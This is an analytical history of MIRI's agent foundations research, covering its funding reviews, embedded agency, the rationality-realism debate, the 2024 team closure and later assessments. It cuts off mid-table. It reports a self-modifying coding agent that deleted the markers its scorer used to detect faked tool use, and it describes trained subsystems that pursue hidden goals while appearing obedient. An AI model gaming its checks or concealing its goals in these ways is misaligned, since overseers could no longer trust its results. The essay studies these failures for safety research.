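The outside academics were well placed to judge whether the proofs were correct, new and difficult. Their low opinion of "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" is good evidence about those papers, especially since Soares largely shared it. It is weaker evidence about the whole program, because the academics saw little of it.

The judgement that the agenda had little potential came mainly from Dewey and the four advisors, who had closer connections to the dispute. Christiano had written papers with MIRI's researchers. Steinhardt had argued against the importance of the Löbian obstacle in 2013. All four advisors had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential agenda based on machine learning. One advisor, who reviewed "Asymptotic Convergence" anonymously, recommended papers by Christiano and Steinhardt as better approaches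 but warned that this was a very biased selection.

Dai worried that the advisors shared a blind spot, since all of them had a background in machine learning or favoured safety research based on it. He noticed that Open Philanthropy didn't seem to have consulted comparable critics before a grant to OpenAI, where Christiano and Amodei then worked. Another commenter couldn't think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and moved towards machine learning. Dai named several regular contributors to MIRI's research forum, including Armstrong, Demski and Eisenstat. But these contributors had ties to MIRI, and Demski and Eisenstat had since joined its staff.

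These ties matter less for the advisors' most definite conclusion, that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI soon. That conclusion depended on a forecast that anyone could check later, and deep learning produced the most capable AI systems of the following decade.

### One favourable review and a larger grant

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. The yearly amount, $1.25 million, was close to what it had decided against in 2016 and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy had made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

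The other main reason was a single, very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Given its advisors' views, it remained sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

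One favourable review can reasonably count for this much if such reviews are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that unusual but valuable research impresses 10% of qualified reviewers, and worthless research impresses 1%. An unimpressed reviewer then lowers the odds that the research is valuable by only about 9%, while an impressed one multiplies them by 10. Ten unimpressed reviewers and one impressed reviewer together multiply the odds by almost 4.

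The calculation assumes that the reviewers judged independently and that the one who was impressed had good reasons. Outsiders couldn't check those reasons, because Open Philanthropy published neither the review nor the reviewer's name.

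## 2018 to 2022: embedded agency and the dispute over whether rationality has exact laws

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) reorganised MIRI's research problems around the idea that a real agent is part of the world it acts on, whereas most theories of rational choice treat the agent as standing outside it. Demski and Garrabrant first published the work in late 2018 as a series of illustrated posts about two characters called Alexei and Emmy.

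### Alexei and Emmy

Hutter's AIXI is a theory of ideal agents like Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. That world is bigger than she is, may contain copies of her, and can damage or alter the parts she is made of. Alexei can compare the results of pressing different buttons, but Emmy will take only one action, so it isn't clear what she would compare it with. Demski and Garrabrant divide her difficulties into four areas, which they see as aspects of one problem.

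In decision theory, the trouble comes from Emmy's knowledge of herself. If she is certain that she won't take action A, the usual formula for the probability of B given A, which is P(B and A)/P(A), comes to 0/0. Agents that search for proofs do no better. Demski and Garrabrant give a version of the five-and-ten problem in which the agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

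(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds any proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Let X be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. Critics of the earlier argument had pointed out that an agent might find some other proof before it reached the proof of X. This version avoids that objection because one proof with x above y makes the agent take the $5, whatever else it finds. If the search is long enough, PA therefore proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the $10 the default. If an agent simply acts on whatever it can prove about the two payoffs, its choice depends on the order of its search.

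The second area is how an agent can model a world too big to fit in its head. Bayesian reasoning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence. Many of its guarantees assume that the true world is on the list, but Emmy can't store even one complete description of a world that contains her. This area also includes logical uncertainty, since she has to predict the results of her own calculations.

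The Löbian obstacle comes under "robust delegation", the problem of building a successor that won't use its intelligence against its builder. The heading also covers problems unrelated to proof, such as how the successor could learn the goals of a less intelligent and inconsistent predecessor. The obstacle had been at the centre of MIRI's technical work in 2013, but by 2018 it was one item in one of four areas.

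The fourth area, subsystem alignment, is the closest to machine learning. An agent that wants to save the world might create a part that only wants to make money, and that part might then propose profitable plans that destroy the world. Such parts can also arise by accident, when a search through a rich enough space of programs selects one that pursues its own goal and has a reason to look obedient. Self-reference matters here only because the agent has to treat its own parts as possible opponents.

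Taylor had connected this danger to MIRI's research in 2017. An AI that could change the world decisively would have to be good at working out the consequences of its actions. If that skill developed inside a trained network rather than in code people understood, it would probably come with a goal nobody had chosen. MIRI hoped to learn how such reasoning works so that designers could put it in the part of the system they understood. Taylor acknowledged that the case for studying decision theory in particular rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for.

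### Fixed points as one skill

When people asked Garrabrant what mathematics they should learn for this work, he suggested either taking the introductory course in every subfield or learning enough to understand all fixed-point theorems. He considered these nearly the same advice. In November 2018 he published *Fixed Points*, a sequence with about 30 exercises that Eisenstat helped to develop.

Garrabrant's summary of the theory, *Fixed Point Discussion* (2018), sorts the theorems into three kinds.

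| Kind | Why there is a fixed point | MIRI results that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Topological (Brouwer, Kakutani) | A continuous function can't get from one side of the diagonal to the other without meeting it | Probabilistic truth predicates, reflective oracles, logical inductors |
| Diagonal (Gödel, Lawvere) | A function receives its own code as input | The Löbian obstacle, cooperation by proof, programs that know their own source code |
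| Iterative (Banach, Tarski) | Applying the function over and over leads to the point | None listed |

The diagonal arguments all use the same construction. Given a function f, define g(x) as f(x(x)), where x(x) means running x on its own code. Then g(g) = f(g(g)), so g(g) is a fixed point of f. William Lawvere's theorem is the most general form of this argument.

Stefan Banach's theorem, the central example of the third kind, covers functions that always bring points closer together by at least some fixed proportion. One such function is "halve the number and add 1". Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on towards 2, and every other starting point also leads to 2. The price rule in the logical induction example isn't such a function, because it leaves two prices as far apart as before.

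Garrabrant taught the three kinds together for two reasons. The theorems come from algebra, analysis, topology, logic and combinatorics, so a student who can prove them has been introduced to each field. They also have different drawbacks, which carry over to whatever researchers build with them. A topological theorem may guarantee several fixed points without providing a way to find them or a reason to prefer one, which is why reflective oracles can't settle which side of the road two drivers should choose.

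One open problem in the sequence combines Lawvere's argument with Brouwer's theorem. Suppose a continuous map assigns each point of a space X a continuous function from X to the interval [0, 1], and every such function is assigned to some point. By Lawvere's argument, every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself then has a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem already guarantees those fixed points, so Garrabrant asked the converse, whether such a space X exists. Its points could represent agents, each of which responds to every other agent with some probability of cooperating, and every continuous way of responding would belong to some agent. Another post in the sequence uses reflective oracles to answer a version of the question.

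### Becoming less confused

None of this explains how to build a safe AI, and MIRI now argued that it wasn't supposed to. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, he was confused at ten about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, but no longer was by twenty, because he had learned the better concepts that mathematicians had worked out.

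Soares illustrated confusion about AI with the idea that some dangers arise only when a system "reasons about the real world". AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, reasons only about a Go board, so it seems safe however much computing power it has. A hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest reasons about the real world, even though many of their beliefs are false. Soares couldn't say exactly what distinguished the two reasoners.

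He worried that people might not need clear concepts to build powerful AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and humans use birth control even though evolution selected their ancestors for reproducing. Gradient descent might likewise produce a capable system with goals its designers hadn't intended. On this view, confused designers could still build such a system, but they couldn't direct it toward the goals they wanted.

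Yudkowsky made the same argument in a 2018 dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem", set in a world where people have aircraft but not calculus or Newton's laws. Beth works at an institute that studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, assuming a perfectly round planet without air. The cannonball stands for the tiling agents of 2013. Alfonso objects that nobody will fire a spaceplane out of a cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

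Alfonso also suspects Beth of wanting mathematical certainty. She answers that the aim is to raise the chance of success above roughly zero, not from 99% to 100%.

The newer defence differs most from the one Fallenstein gave in 2013 in what the proofs are for. Fallenstein argued that an AI would need proofs to keep its goals through billions of rewrites. In the newer defence, researchers use proofs to find out whether they understand a simplified problem, so the defence holds even if the AI never rewrites itself or proves theorems. By this standard, logical induction is a success even though no machine learning researcher uses it, because before 2016 nobody could write down a satisfactory theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts.

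Soares conceded that MIRI had to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, wrote that without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

Readers disagreed about how much the dialogue's analogy proved. Several wrote that they finally understood why MIRI studied tiling agents. Another said it had made them less convinced, partly because they expected AI researchers to be more competent than Alfonso. One objection was that engineers learned to reach the Moon partly by launching rockets and seeing what happened. MIRI's reply was that a mistake with a sufficiently powerful AI might be impossible to correct, but the dialogue doesn't include that argument. It also assumes that something like Newton's laws governs how to aim an AI.

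### Momentum or fitness

In September 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo had named this assumption "realism about rationality". He contrasted momentum, which has an exact equation, with evolutionary fitness, which is just as important in biology but has no simple formula because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought MIRI treated intelligence like momentum, but he expected it to be more like fitness, mainly because human brains and neural networks, the best examples available, are both messy.

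If Ngo was right, there may be no ideal decision theory and no single correct probability for a reasoner with limited time, and contradictory preferences may be harmless. A friend had told Ngo that accepting a contradiction in one's moral views was like accepting that 51 is prime, and that such a contradiction would break the thinking of a much larger mind. Ngo replied that a much smarter mind might still consist of loosely connected parts, and that there might be no single right way to make a person smarter.

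Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, answered that biologists do study fitness mathematically. She expected a theory of intelligence to help engineers in the way that complexity theory helps programmers. A programmer who learns that a problem takes exponential time still doesn't know how to write the best program for it, but does know to look for special cases. Daniel Filan, by contrast, accepted the label. He expected a theory of limited reasoners to be about as neat as electromagnetism, and said that otherwise he would put more effort into studying deep learning empirically.

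Demski did not believe there was a "true rationality" to discover, but still defended the work because making AI safe seemed hopeless while people were so confused about what they meant by words like "agency". Demski later added that a theory can be valuable without giving exact predictions. Nobody can calculate an organism's fitness from first principles, but biologists are much better off with the theory of evolution than without it.

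Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, found this comparison unconvincing. He argued that engineers can stack many layers on a description only if it is almost never wrong. A programmer who writes "x + y", for example, can ignore the circuits that do the addition because "this adds two numbers" is that reliable. Less exact theories support conclusions only about things close to them, as when the theory of evolution gives doctors a reason not to overuse antibiotics. Shah thought, with low confidence, that MIRI's theories would remain inexact and that real AI systems were at least two layers away from them.

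By 2020 Ngo had narrowed his claim. He now doubted that it helps to study intelligence by taking it to the limit. The idea of a perfectly fit organism makes little sense, he said, and the idea of perfect rationality might not either. Demski partly agreed, but argued that logical induction goes in the opposite direction, from an unlimited reasoner towards a limited one. Both had a point, since a logical inductor can run on a computer, unlike AIXI, but nearly all of its theoretical guarantees hold only in the limit.

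*Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, notes that researchers did not agree on what the dispute was about. In a comment on Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), Ngo wrote that he now held something very close to the position he had criticised, and that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### Four different cases for the work

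Part of the confusion arose because supporters of highly reliable agent design (HRAD) gave different reasons for it, sometimes without noticing. Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguished four such reasons in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*. The four lead to different predictions, so different evidence would count against each.

| Case | Intended result | Evidence against it |
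|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge, such as ways in which decision procedures fail | The results help people build powerful AI more than they help make it safe |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without an exact theory | Other research yields equally clear concepts, or people who have them are no better at making AI safe |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe advanced AI | Theories of ideal reasoning keep failing to produce working systems, or advanced AI arrives first by another route |
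| Prediction | A theory that predicts roughly what any agent will do | Agents that fit the theory's assumptions don't behave as it predicts |

The first case is modest, but supporters of the other three claim that HRAD is the most important kind of safety research, and that without it nobody could align an AI smarter than people. For this to be true, research based on machine learning must also be unlikely to succeed.

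Wei Dai argued that decision theory could be incidentally useful by revealing failures that designers would otherwise miss. But he also raised the main objection, that such work could speed up AI, and he had earlier stopped doing it partly for that reason.

The case for precise specification has weakened the most. Demski expected people would one day be able to build agents from the ground up, but the most capable systems of the 2020s all came from training neural networks. A theory of how to specify agents precisely may still be possible, but this history suggests it won't arrive in time to shape the first very powerful systems unless someone finds a way to apply it to neural networks.

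Prediction is a more ambitious goal because the theory would have to work for every agent, not just one that its designers chose. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for this goal, although Dewey's critique could be read as an attack on it. Its main supporter was John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, who compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the behaviour of a gas without following every particle. Kosoy thought the goal too ambitious because no algorithm can work out the behaviour of arbitrary programs. Such a theory would at least be easy to test on existing AI systems.

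Deconfusion is the hardest justification to refute, because a theorem that nobody applies can still count as progress, and a failure to find one can count as evidence of how deep the confusion is. The fairest test is probably to compare MIRI's approach with others. Ngo argued that cognitive science and machine learning also clear up confusion about minds, and he wanted MIRI to draw more on cognitive science and less on logic. If researchers using those fields developed better concepts for judging AI systems, the case for MIRI's approach would be much weaker.

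### The research that MIRI didn't publish

During this debate, MIRI put most of its effort into other projects, which relied much more on programming. According to MIRI, it took these on in 2017 and later hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. The new work grew out of ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Its most ambitious goal was to find a general optimisation method, as an alternative to gradient descent, that people could understand and direct from the start.

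Soares didn't expect the new methods to compete with deep learning on speed or to classify pictures of cats any time soon. He saw writing software to test intuitions as another way to become less confused. The methods were attractive in practice because good engineers could contribute, whereas the older agenda had needed a rare kind of mathematician. He also reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling agents problem, and promised to describe it in a paper soon, or at least eventually.

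Soares gave no technical details, because MIRI had decided to keep most results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. One reason was that a good theory of safe AI might also help people build dangerous AI, and nobody could tell in advance which insights would do so. Soares said a new insight might be like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors without making computers any faster, and so be harmless to publish. Or it might be like probability theory, which couldn't recognise a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning.

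Another reason was that MIRI's researchers reported avoiding whole lines of thought when they expected to publish, because they would first have to consider whether an idea was dangerous. They felt freer in closed retreats. Soares also thought that explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders took time and did them little good.

He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, because recruiting people, getting feedback and persuading donors would be harder. The policy also made an outside assessment like the one in 2016 impossible for this part of the work.

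The only published assessment is MIRI's own. Its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Progress had also been too slow, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling the work back and looking for new approaches.

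MIRI spent just over $7.4 million in 2020, more than four times as much as in 2015. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project. MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about the approaches that other organisations favoured. Outsiders were told that the attempt had failed, but not what MIRI had tried, so they couldn't learn much from the failure.

### Leaving provability behind

MIRI continued its public work on agent foundations after the setback, until it changed its strategy in 2024, but the subject was changing. The two public results that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 still addressed the questions of "Embedded Agency" but made little use of Löb's theorem.

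Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming in advance where the agent ends and the world begins. A frame is a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is something the environment could do, and each cell contains the world that results. The same situation can have many frames. A company can be the agent, with everyone else as its environment, or one employee can be the agent, with the rest of the company as part of the environment. Garrabrant studied how frames relate, including what makes one agent part of another.

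In 2021 he followed this with finite factored sets, which treat time in a similar way. The model starts with a finite set of possible worlds, each a combination of independent factors, like the results of several coin flips. One variable comes before another if the factors that determine the first are among those that determine the second. "The first flip" therefore comes before "the number of heads in two flips", even though the model doesn't include time explicitly. This is relevant to problems like Newcomb's, where an agent's decision seems to affect a prediction made earlier.

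Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism deals with Emmy's second difficulty, that the true world isn't on her list. A hypothesis in this theory can describe only part of the world. For example, it might specify that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and leave the others unspecified. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case the hypothesis allows, so it can benefit from the pattern it has found without fully modeling the rest of the world.

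Kosoy's larger plan was to define mathematically what it means for an AI to be aligned, find a practical algorithm, and prove that it meets the definition. If that proof was impossible, she would settle for one about a similar but slower algorithm. Shah was more optimistic about this plan than about the rest of HRAD because it directly concerned the system that people would eventually build.

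## 2023 to 2026: MIRI closes its team, and researchers judge what the program left

By late 2023, MIRI's leaders thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected, and in a poll of most of the institute's researchers that autumn, the median estimate was nine years until human-level general AI. But politicians and the public had been more willing to listen than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week.

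In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication before research. It wanted an international agreement to halt work on AI smarter than people. According to Harlan Stewart, who revived MIRI's newsletter soon afterwards, the institute was also starting a team to study the technical side of regulation. The team had two members and hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year. One of them, research manager Lisa Thiergart, publicly disagreed with the new priorities. Thiergart thought that MIRI's long-term strength was research, and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce a theoretical basis for safety standards.

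### Why the team had to leave

In June 2024 MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and backed it within the institute, but as AI advanced they had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or hosting it as a separate group that raised its own money, but decided against both.

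One reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) found the team's closure puzzling, because an organisation that wants to pause AI development should want people working on the problems the pause would give them time to solve. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, although Bensinger was glad that the field existed.

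This suggests that lack of time wasn't the only reason, since a long enough pause would have provided enough. By then, Soares and Yudkowsky had concluded that people at their present level of intelligence shouldn't attempt alignment at all. They wanted people to find ways of making humans smarter first, and to leave alignment to those smarter humans. The reader had anticipated this too, and replied that smarter humans would still benefit from as much earlier work as possible.

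Demski described the closure from the team's side in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). Discussions leading up to it took much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year, and grant and job applications took more after that. Demski was also tired of secrecy. People at MIRI had always had the idea that if the researchers came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but Demski never learned what. Soares had defended private research in 2018 partly because it let people think more freely, but Demski had the impression that it slowed the work because nobody outside could respond to it.

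Demski planned to keep studying tiling. The original purpose was to find conditions under which an AI would preserve safety properties in its successors, but Demski also wanted to work out when people can justifiably trust an AI. In the comments on *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski explained that both problems involve trusting a system without being able to predict it in detail. "Understanding Trust" followed the next year.

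### Eight people out of six hundred

One person who tried to find the team a new home had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that AI might soon be able to speed up this kind of research and that somebody should be ready to take advantage of it. After talking to the team, this person decided that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. A new body called AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI members but received relatively little, and most of them still had to apply for grants individually. Demski also invited readers to fund the research directly through monthly subscriptions, and at least one took the $500 tier.

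The best available figures come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), in which Stephen McAleese estimated the full-time staff of every technical AI safety organisation he could find. Three active groups appear under agent foundations:

| Group | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Dovetail | 5 |
| CORAL | 2 |
| Orthogonal | 1 |
| All technical AI safety organisations | 604 |

MIRI's entry, which ends in 2024, lists ten people. McAleese had put the whole technical field at about 300 people in 2022, so the field doubled while its oldest branch lost its largest team. These numbers are rough, because McAleese looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications and then made what he called an intuitive guess. The list also leaves out independent researchers such as Demski and Garrabrant, who might make up a large part of such a small branch.

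CORAL pursues Kosoy's plan for a mathematical theory of aligned AI. Dovetail, Altair's group, states its mission as helping humanity deal safely with powerful AI through mathematical research into what AI agents are. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* quotes this statement with approval.

### Self-improvement by testing

The original case for the program included the prediction that AI would help write its successors, and AI now does. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for its "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research likely caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic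 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

But developers train each new network, test it and decide whether to release it, so no model has to prove anything about the next one. The chain is also much shorter than the billions of rewrites that Fallenstein had in mind. If each of ten generations carries a 1% risk of going wrong, there is about a 90% chance that all ten go well. The remaining 10% risk would still be alarming if a failure could kill everyone. But a 1% risk per step is a much looser target than one in 100 billion, and the argument that only proof could reach the stricter target depended on the longer chain.

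One system does rewrite its own code repeatedly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the *Darwin Gödel Machine* after Schmidhuber's design but dropped its requirement of proof, on the grounds that nobody can in practice prove most changes beneficial. It works like this:

1. The first agent is a small program that passes coding problems to a language model, runs commands and edits files. It becomes the first entry in an archive.
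2. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
3. A language model studies problems that the parent failed and suggests an improvement. The parent then makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding problems. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

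After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, while the first agent solved 20%. On a second benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The check in step 4 is a crude, experimental version of tiling, since it keeps only agents that can produce further agents. The problem posed by Löb's theorem doesn't arise because no agent has to prove that its successor can be trusted. The agents don't control the archive, the tests or the rules for choosing parents, and the language model that does most of the reasoning never changes. An AI that could rewrite those parts as well would be closer to what Schmidhuber and MIRI were worried about.

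The experiments also showed how tests can fail. In one, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for not pretending to have used a tool. One agent scored well by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect the pretence. A Gödel machine with the same scoring rule would have done the same, because it is easy to prove that removing the markers raises the score. MIRI's early writers would have seen the result as a reason to distrust tests, but the fault was in the scoring rule, and requiring a proof would not have fixed it.

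Events have supported the premise that AI would help build AI and counted against the premise that only proof could make this workable. They haven't settled whether people could still correct a system far more capable than themselves. *What just happened?* credits Christiano with predicting, against Yudkowsky, that AI would approach that level gradually. This gradual progress has left more time for correction than the early argument allowed.

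MIRI believes the rise of deep learning made AI safety harder to achieve. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a critic complained that the institute had kept its old conclusions even though AI had developed very differently than the institute had imagined. A MIRI employee replied that the conclusions had never depended on a particular type of AI. The employee added that safety would have been hard to achieve even in a machine people understood, and that companies were now growing systems nobody understands.

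This is a reasonable defence of the warning, but not of the remedy. The remedy depends on an engineer choosing a decision rule that a theorem covers, and someone who trains a network doesn't write its rule and may not be able to find out afterwards what it is.

### Whether better provers revive the old approach

AI has meanwhile become very good at the kind of work the early program wanted machines to do, including writing proofs that a computer can check. Fallenstein replied in 2013 to the objection that formal verification scales badly by suggesting that an AI might be much better at it than people, and this progress strengthens that reply.

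Better provers don't remove the Löbian obstacle, though, because it limits what a formal system can prove, however fast the search is. Somebody would also have to define, in a formal language, what it means for a trained network to be safe.

Demski, Altair, Ngo and Slepnev, who have all written about the field recently, don't propose going back to agents that act only on proofs. Demski is interested in using current AI to speed up safety research, and the unpublished open letter expressed the same hope. Under that plan, AI would help people develop the theory, which is a more modest goal than building an AI that proves each of its own rewrites safe. Mateusz Bagiński, a reader of Altair's 2025 post, came to think that whiteboards, a lot of paper and Lean might be enough to understand agents.

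Work on provable safety continues elsewhere. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only one person under "provably safe AI", at ARIA, a British government agency. That count understates the activity because ARIA mainly funds research by others.

### A field without experiments

People often ask agent foundations researchers what experiments they plan to run. In August 2025, Altair tried to explain why the question doesn't suit their field. Agents are a real phenomenon, but powerful ones don't exist yet, and building one just to study it would be too dangerous. Altair thought researchers already had enough information about agents from ordinary life and lacked only the right concepts, which they would have to find through mathematics. Altair's model was computer science, where people designed general-purpose programming languages before they had general-purpose computers, and worked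 out much of the theory of quantum computing before building quantum computers.

In the most popular comment on the post, an anonymous outsider argued that elegance is poor evidence that a model fits the world, because people hear about the few pieces of pure mathematics that later became useful and never about the rest. The commenter added that computation might just be an unusually lucky case of an informal idea with a neat formal version.

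The critic also objected that researchers had plenty to experiment on, including people, who behave like ideal agents in some ways and not in others, and current AI models, which are easy to test. A theory that explains nothing about either is hard to trust when applied to the first dangerous AI, especially as Soares himself expected the first such minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess".

Another commenter, aysja, answered with cases in which thinking came before testing, such as Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be a crystal without a repeating pattern. The commenter added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that counting failures ignores how valuable the successes were. The critic replied that such ideas had succeeded only because scientists then tested them and threw out the bad ones.

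Altair partly conceded the point, explaining that "experiments" had meant things like training neural networks and that Altair did worry constantly about whether assumptions matched reality. But after more than three years there was still no theory definite enough to test, and Altair wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more, which left funders with no date by which to expect results.

Two readers also corrected Altair's claim that Alan Turing studied computation in order to build better computers. Turing's 1936 paper set out to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and his practical work on computers came later. This partly helps Altair's case, since it shows that a theory can become useful without anybody planning it. But it also removes the main precedent for doing mathematics now so that engineers can use it later.

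Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, which deals with energies far beyond the reach of experiment, and asked for testable predictions about existing systems. Cole Wyeth, who had helped extend the grain of truth result, offered one. Wyeth had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's universal distribution, and they apparently do. Wyeth called the connection "very loose". The prediction, which draws more on Solomonoff's work than on MIRI's, was the only tested one that anyone offered in the discussion.

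### Ngo's defence and Slepnev's reply

When Ngo published his retrospective on AI alignment in August 2026, he had been working on agent foundations for two years, after largely dismissing it for five. He now thinks science advances when people find new concepts that replace the old way of describing a subject. He argues that most alignment researchers have given up on this and only improve existing systems. One of Anthropic's most senior alignment researchers had told him that the best way to track their progress was to use Claude and see how aligned it was. Ngo considers agent foundations the only branch of alignment research that consistently looks for new concepts, so it is the only one he would encourage in general.

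He counts cooperation through Löb's theorem among the community's deep insights, though he admits that nobody has yet built on it in a way that makes its depth obvious. He also reports that a professor of logic called the 2013 paper on probabilistic truth groundbreaking and thought it belonged in every logic textbook.

Ngo partly blames funders for the field's small size. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI, compared with $3.75 million for MIRI. He believes this shaped what people now mean by alignment research. But funding can't explain everything. MIRI spent over $7 million in 2020, when its most ambitious project was failing, and Soares didn't attribute that failure to money.

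Slepnev replied, with "a bit of allergy to overselling", that the field has little connection to the AIs that companies are building. He found the work "extremely fun" and left it to others to decide whether it deserved money or prestige. The main result on cooperation by proof was his, so it is hard to dismiss his view as uninformed. Ngo acknowledged that readers might suspect him of promoting his own research.

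The 2018 dispute over whether intelligence has exact laws also resumed in the comments. One sceptic thought that even studying human intelligence would be more relevant. Someone replied that before Newton, people could have doubted that there was a simple theory of motion, and before Darwin, they could have doubted that there was one of living things. A subject that is really messy looks much like one that nobody understands yet. This is a good reason not to rule out a simple theory of intelligence, but it applies equally to every subject that never got a simple theory.

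In *What just happened?*, Ngo accepts that his opponents correctly predicted that people would come much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But he thinks both MIRI and Christiano drew the wrong conclusion, because they valued such understanding mainly as a way to build a safe AI from scratch. Ngo hopes researchers can use this understanding to align neural networks that others have built without it. This would require the link between theory and trained networks that Dewey couldn't find in 2017.

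The disagreement is partly about what counts as agent foundations. A commenter who thought practical safety research had improved a great deal cited several mathematical theories of learning and agency as examples. Ngo replied that none of them had required hands-on work with language models, and that at least two belonged to agent foundations. If such theories count, the field is doing better than MIRI's record suggests, but it also includes work that MIRI had little to do with.

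Some people reject the choice between theory and practice. In the discussion of *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, one participant wrote that if the only options are "building useless castles in the sky or playing in the mud", people should shelve the whole enterprise. The post's author replied that regulation to prevent superintelligence mattered far more than either kind of research, much the same position that MIRI's leaders had reached.

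### Methods, theory, concepts and people

These verdicts are easier to compare if we separate four things a research program can contribute: methods for working systems, results that other theorists use, concepts, and trained people.

No AI company appears to use proof-based agents, reflective oracles or logical inductors in a product. The safety method that did reach products was training on human feedback, which came from machine learning. Companies don't publish everything, and MIRI kept most of its results from 2017 to 2020 private, so the program may have had some influence that outsiders can't see. But companies are unlikely to be secretly using its best-known constructions, because the logical induction algorithm is far too slow for practical use and no computer can implement a reflective oracle.

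Academic theorists have made more use of the work, though only a few have done so. The clearest cases are Google's recent work with reflective oracles and logicians' work building on the 2013 results on probability and truth. The praise Ngo heard from a logic professor is encouraging, but it is one unnamed person's opinion, reported secondhand. Citation counts would help, particularly if they separated out citations by people with ties to MIRI. Nobody seems to have published such a count, and even the total would be hard to interpret because some logicians cited the 2013 paper only as an unpublished manuscript.

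The evidence that the program's concepts were influential is mostly testimony from people close to it. When a potential donor asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell, a MIRI employee replied in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. The employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI, but gave no examples.

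Ngo is more specific, pointing to the idea that a trained system may have goals different from the objective it was trained on, which now seems so obvious that people forget it was new. A commenter on his retrospective traced research on deceptive AI more to theoretical work than to machine learning. If they are right, the most influential part of "Embedded Agency" was its section on subsystems, which made the least use of self-reference. Someone could check this by tracing where later papers got their terms, but no one seems to have done so either.

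The program's effect on people is easier to see, at least for those who became prominent.

| Person | Part in the program | Later work |
|---|---|---|
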